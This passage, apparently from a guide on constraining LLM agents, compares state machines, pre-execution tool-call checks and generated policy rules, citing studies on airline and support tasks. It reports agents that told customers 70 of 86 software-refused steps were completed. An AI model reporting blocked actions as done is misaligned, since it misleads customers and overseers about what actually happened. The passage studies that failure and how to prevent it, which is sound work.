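The robot agent in *Adding Determinism to a Dialogue Agent for a Robotic Environment* (Garcia, Cocola and Aceta, 2026) gives software firmer control. An operator shows a robot arm how to move objects, and a spoken-dialogue agent signals the robot when each recording starts and ends. The operator must start a series, prepare the picking area, record one or more demonstrations, and close the series, in that order.

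Garcia and colleagues compared two versions of a system. In one, a single prompt contained all the rules. In the other, a first model call identified what the operator wanted to do, code checked whether the current state allowed it, and a second call wrote the reply. They tested six models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, two of them both with and without thinking. Each of these eight configurations handled 166 turns, and one person marked the results.

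Averaged over five scenarios, the state machine chose the right action more often in all eight configurations. The gain ranged from 1 point for Qwen3 14B with thinking to 30 points for Llama 3.1 8B. It was not uniform, though:

| Model and scenario | Right actions, single prompt | Right actions, state machine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, long session | 38 of 58 | 56 of 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, long session | 10 of 58 | 12 of 58 |
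| GPT-OSS 20B, long session | 54 of 58 | 48 of 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, operator makes mistakes | 24 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

The state machine can reject an action that comes too early, but it depends on the first model call to identify which action the operator meant. If that call misinterprets "I'm done", even correct code will update the state wrongly or reject a valid request. This probably explains why the smallest model gained so little in long sessions, where one would expect a stored state to help most. On modest hardware, the extra call also added 2 to 7 seconds per turn in most configurations and about 40 seconds in the two slowest.

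### Checking a tool call before it runs

A company can leave the conversation to the model and control only its actions. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, did this in the airline domain of τ²-bench, where tools carry out any well-formed request even if the policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures they observed, the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

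They wrote four checks as ordinary code. Each takes the proposed call and the current database and either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One check stops the agent from cancelling tickets that don't qualify, another stops it from changing the number of passengers, a third covers baggage charges, and the last blocks changes to records that the agent hasn't read.

GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded rose from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, went from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation. With the checks in place, two models passed this task in all 16 attempts, because the code checks the booking rather than the customer's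 claims.

The checks varied in quality:

| Check | Calls blocked | Blocked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 |
| Number of passengers | 9 | 9 |

Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation check. Their removal test supports this only weakly, since removing that check from a set of five lowered success by just 2 points. Removing any of the others raised success, which suggests that some checks lowered success even when most of their decisions were right.

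Blocking a call doesn't complete the task. In one case, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five attempts. Extra checks brought no improvement in the retail domain, where the tools already reject most forbidden requests.

Writing these checks by hand takes time, but having a model write them can introduce errors. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model turn a policy into rules for tool calls. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before any action, and the model's rule blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookups that perform it, so no conversation could have proceeded. Their software therefore tests candidate rules for such faults. For the airline policy, it repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules.

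With the surviving rules in place, the share of changes that broke the airline policy fell from 66.3% (234 of 353) to 2.6% (3 of 116). The number of compliant changes fell only from 119 to 113, so the rules prevented nearly all violations without stopping much legitimate work. The starting rate was 36.8% if the policy is read as letting a customer's single "yes" cover several changes.

When software refuses a step, the agent also has to tell the customer. In one of Zhang and colleagues' configurations, the software blocked forbidden steps but did not notify the agent until the next turn, so the agent's replies falsely reported 70 of 86 refused steps as completed. When the software notified the agent on the same turn, the replies reported none of 89 refused steps as completed.

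### Which failures remain

| Option | What it mainly prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| State label in every reply | Losing the state between turns | Wrong labels, and steps skipped despite a right label |
| One step released at a time | Jumping ahead, and answering without the procedure | False reports that a step is done, wrong choices within a step, and errors in the procedure |
| Software selects the state | Miscounting, and actions in the wrong order | Misread messages, and errors in the state machine |
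| Software checks tool calls | Forbidden actions that the records reveal | Omitted steps, and false statements to the customer |

None of these options reliably corrects a misjudged trigger, and more control can make the error more harmful. When Zhang and colleagues had a model reword the user's requests, their software matched about 98% of them to the right step, down from 100%. Success with full enforcement fell from 100% to 78%, while agents that had only the conversation or a checklist did no worse. On a separate benchmark in which the agent must recognise a cue in free text, Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.63 with the conversation alone, 0.72 with a record of the state, and 0.55 when software enforced its own reading of the cue. The software refused about 22 choices in each run, of which 17 were correct.

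Suppose the customer's second complaint in the support protocol is a sarcastic "Great, another perfect bill." If a model classifies it as calm, the written label stays at 0b, the software's count stays at one, and a server that releases steps never releases the identity check. The conversation goes smoothly without the check, and no record shows that one was due.

A rule that depends only on recorded facts avoids this problem. Software can refuse any transfer that has no ticket, regardless of the customer's mood, but it can't make the agent start a transfer that is due. *MENTOR* (2026) addresses this by combining blocks with advice about outstanding steps, though that advice still depends on detecting that a step is outstanding. The company could also change the protocol to require the identity check before the agent opens any account. This would add a lookup for customers who never complain,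 but software could enforce the check without having to recognise a complaint.
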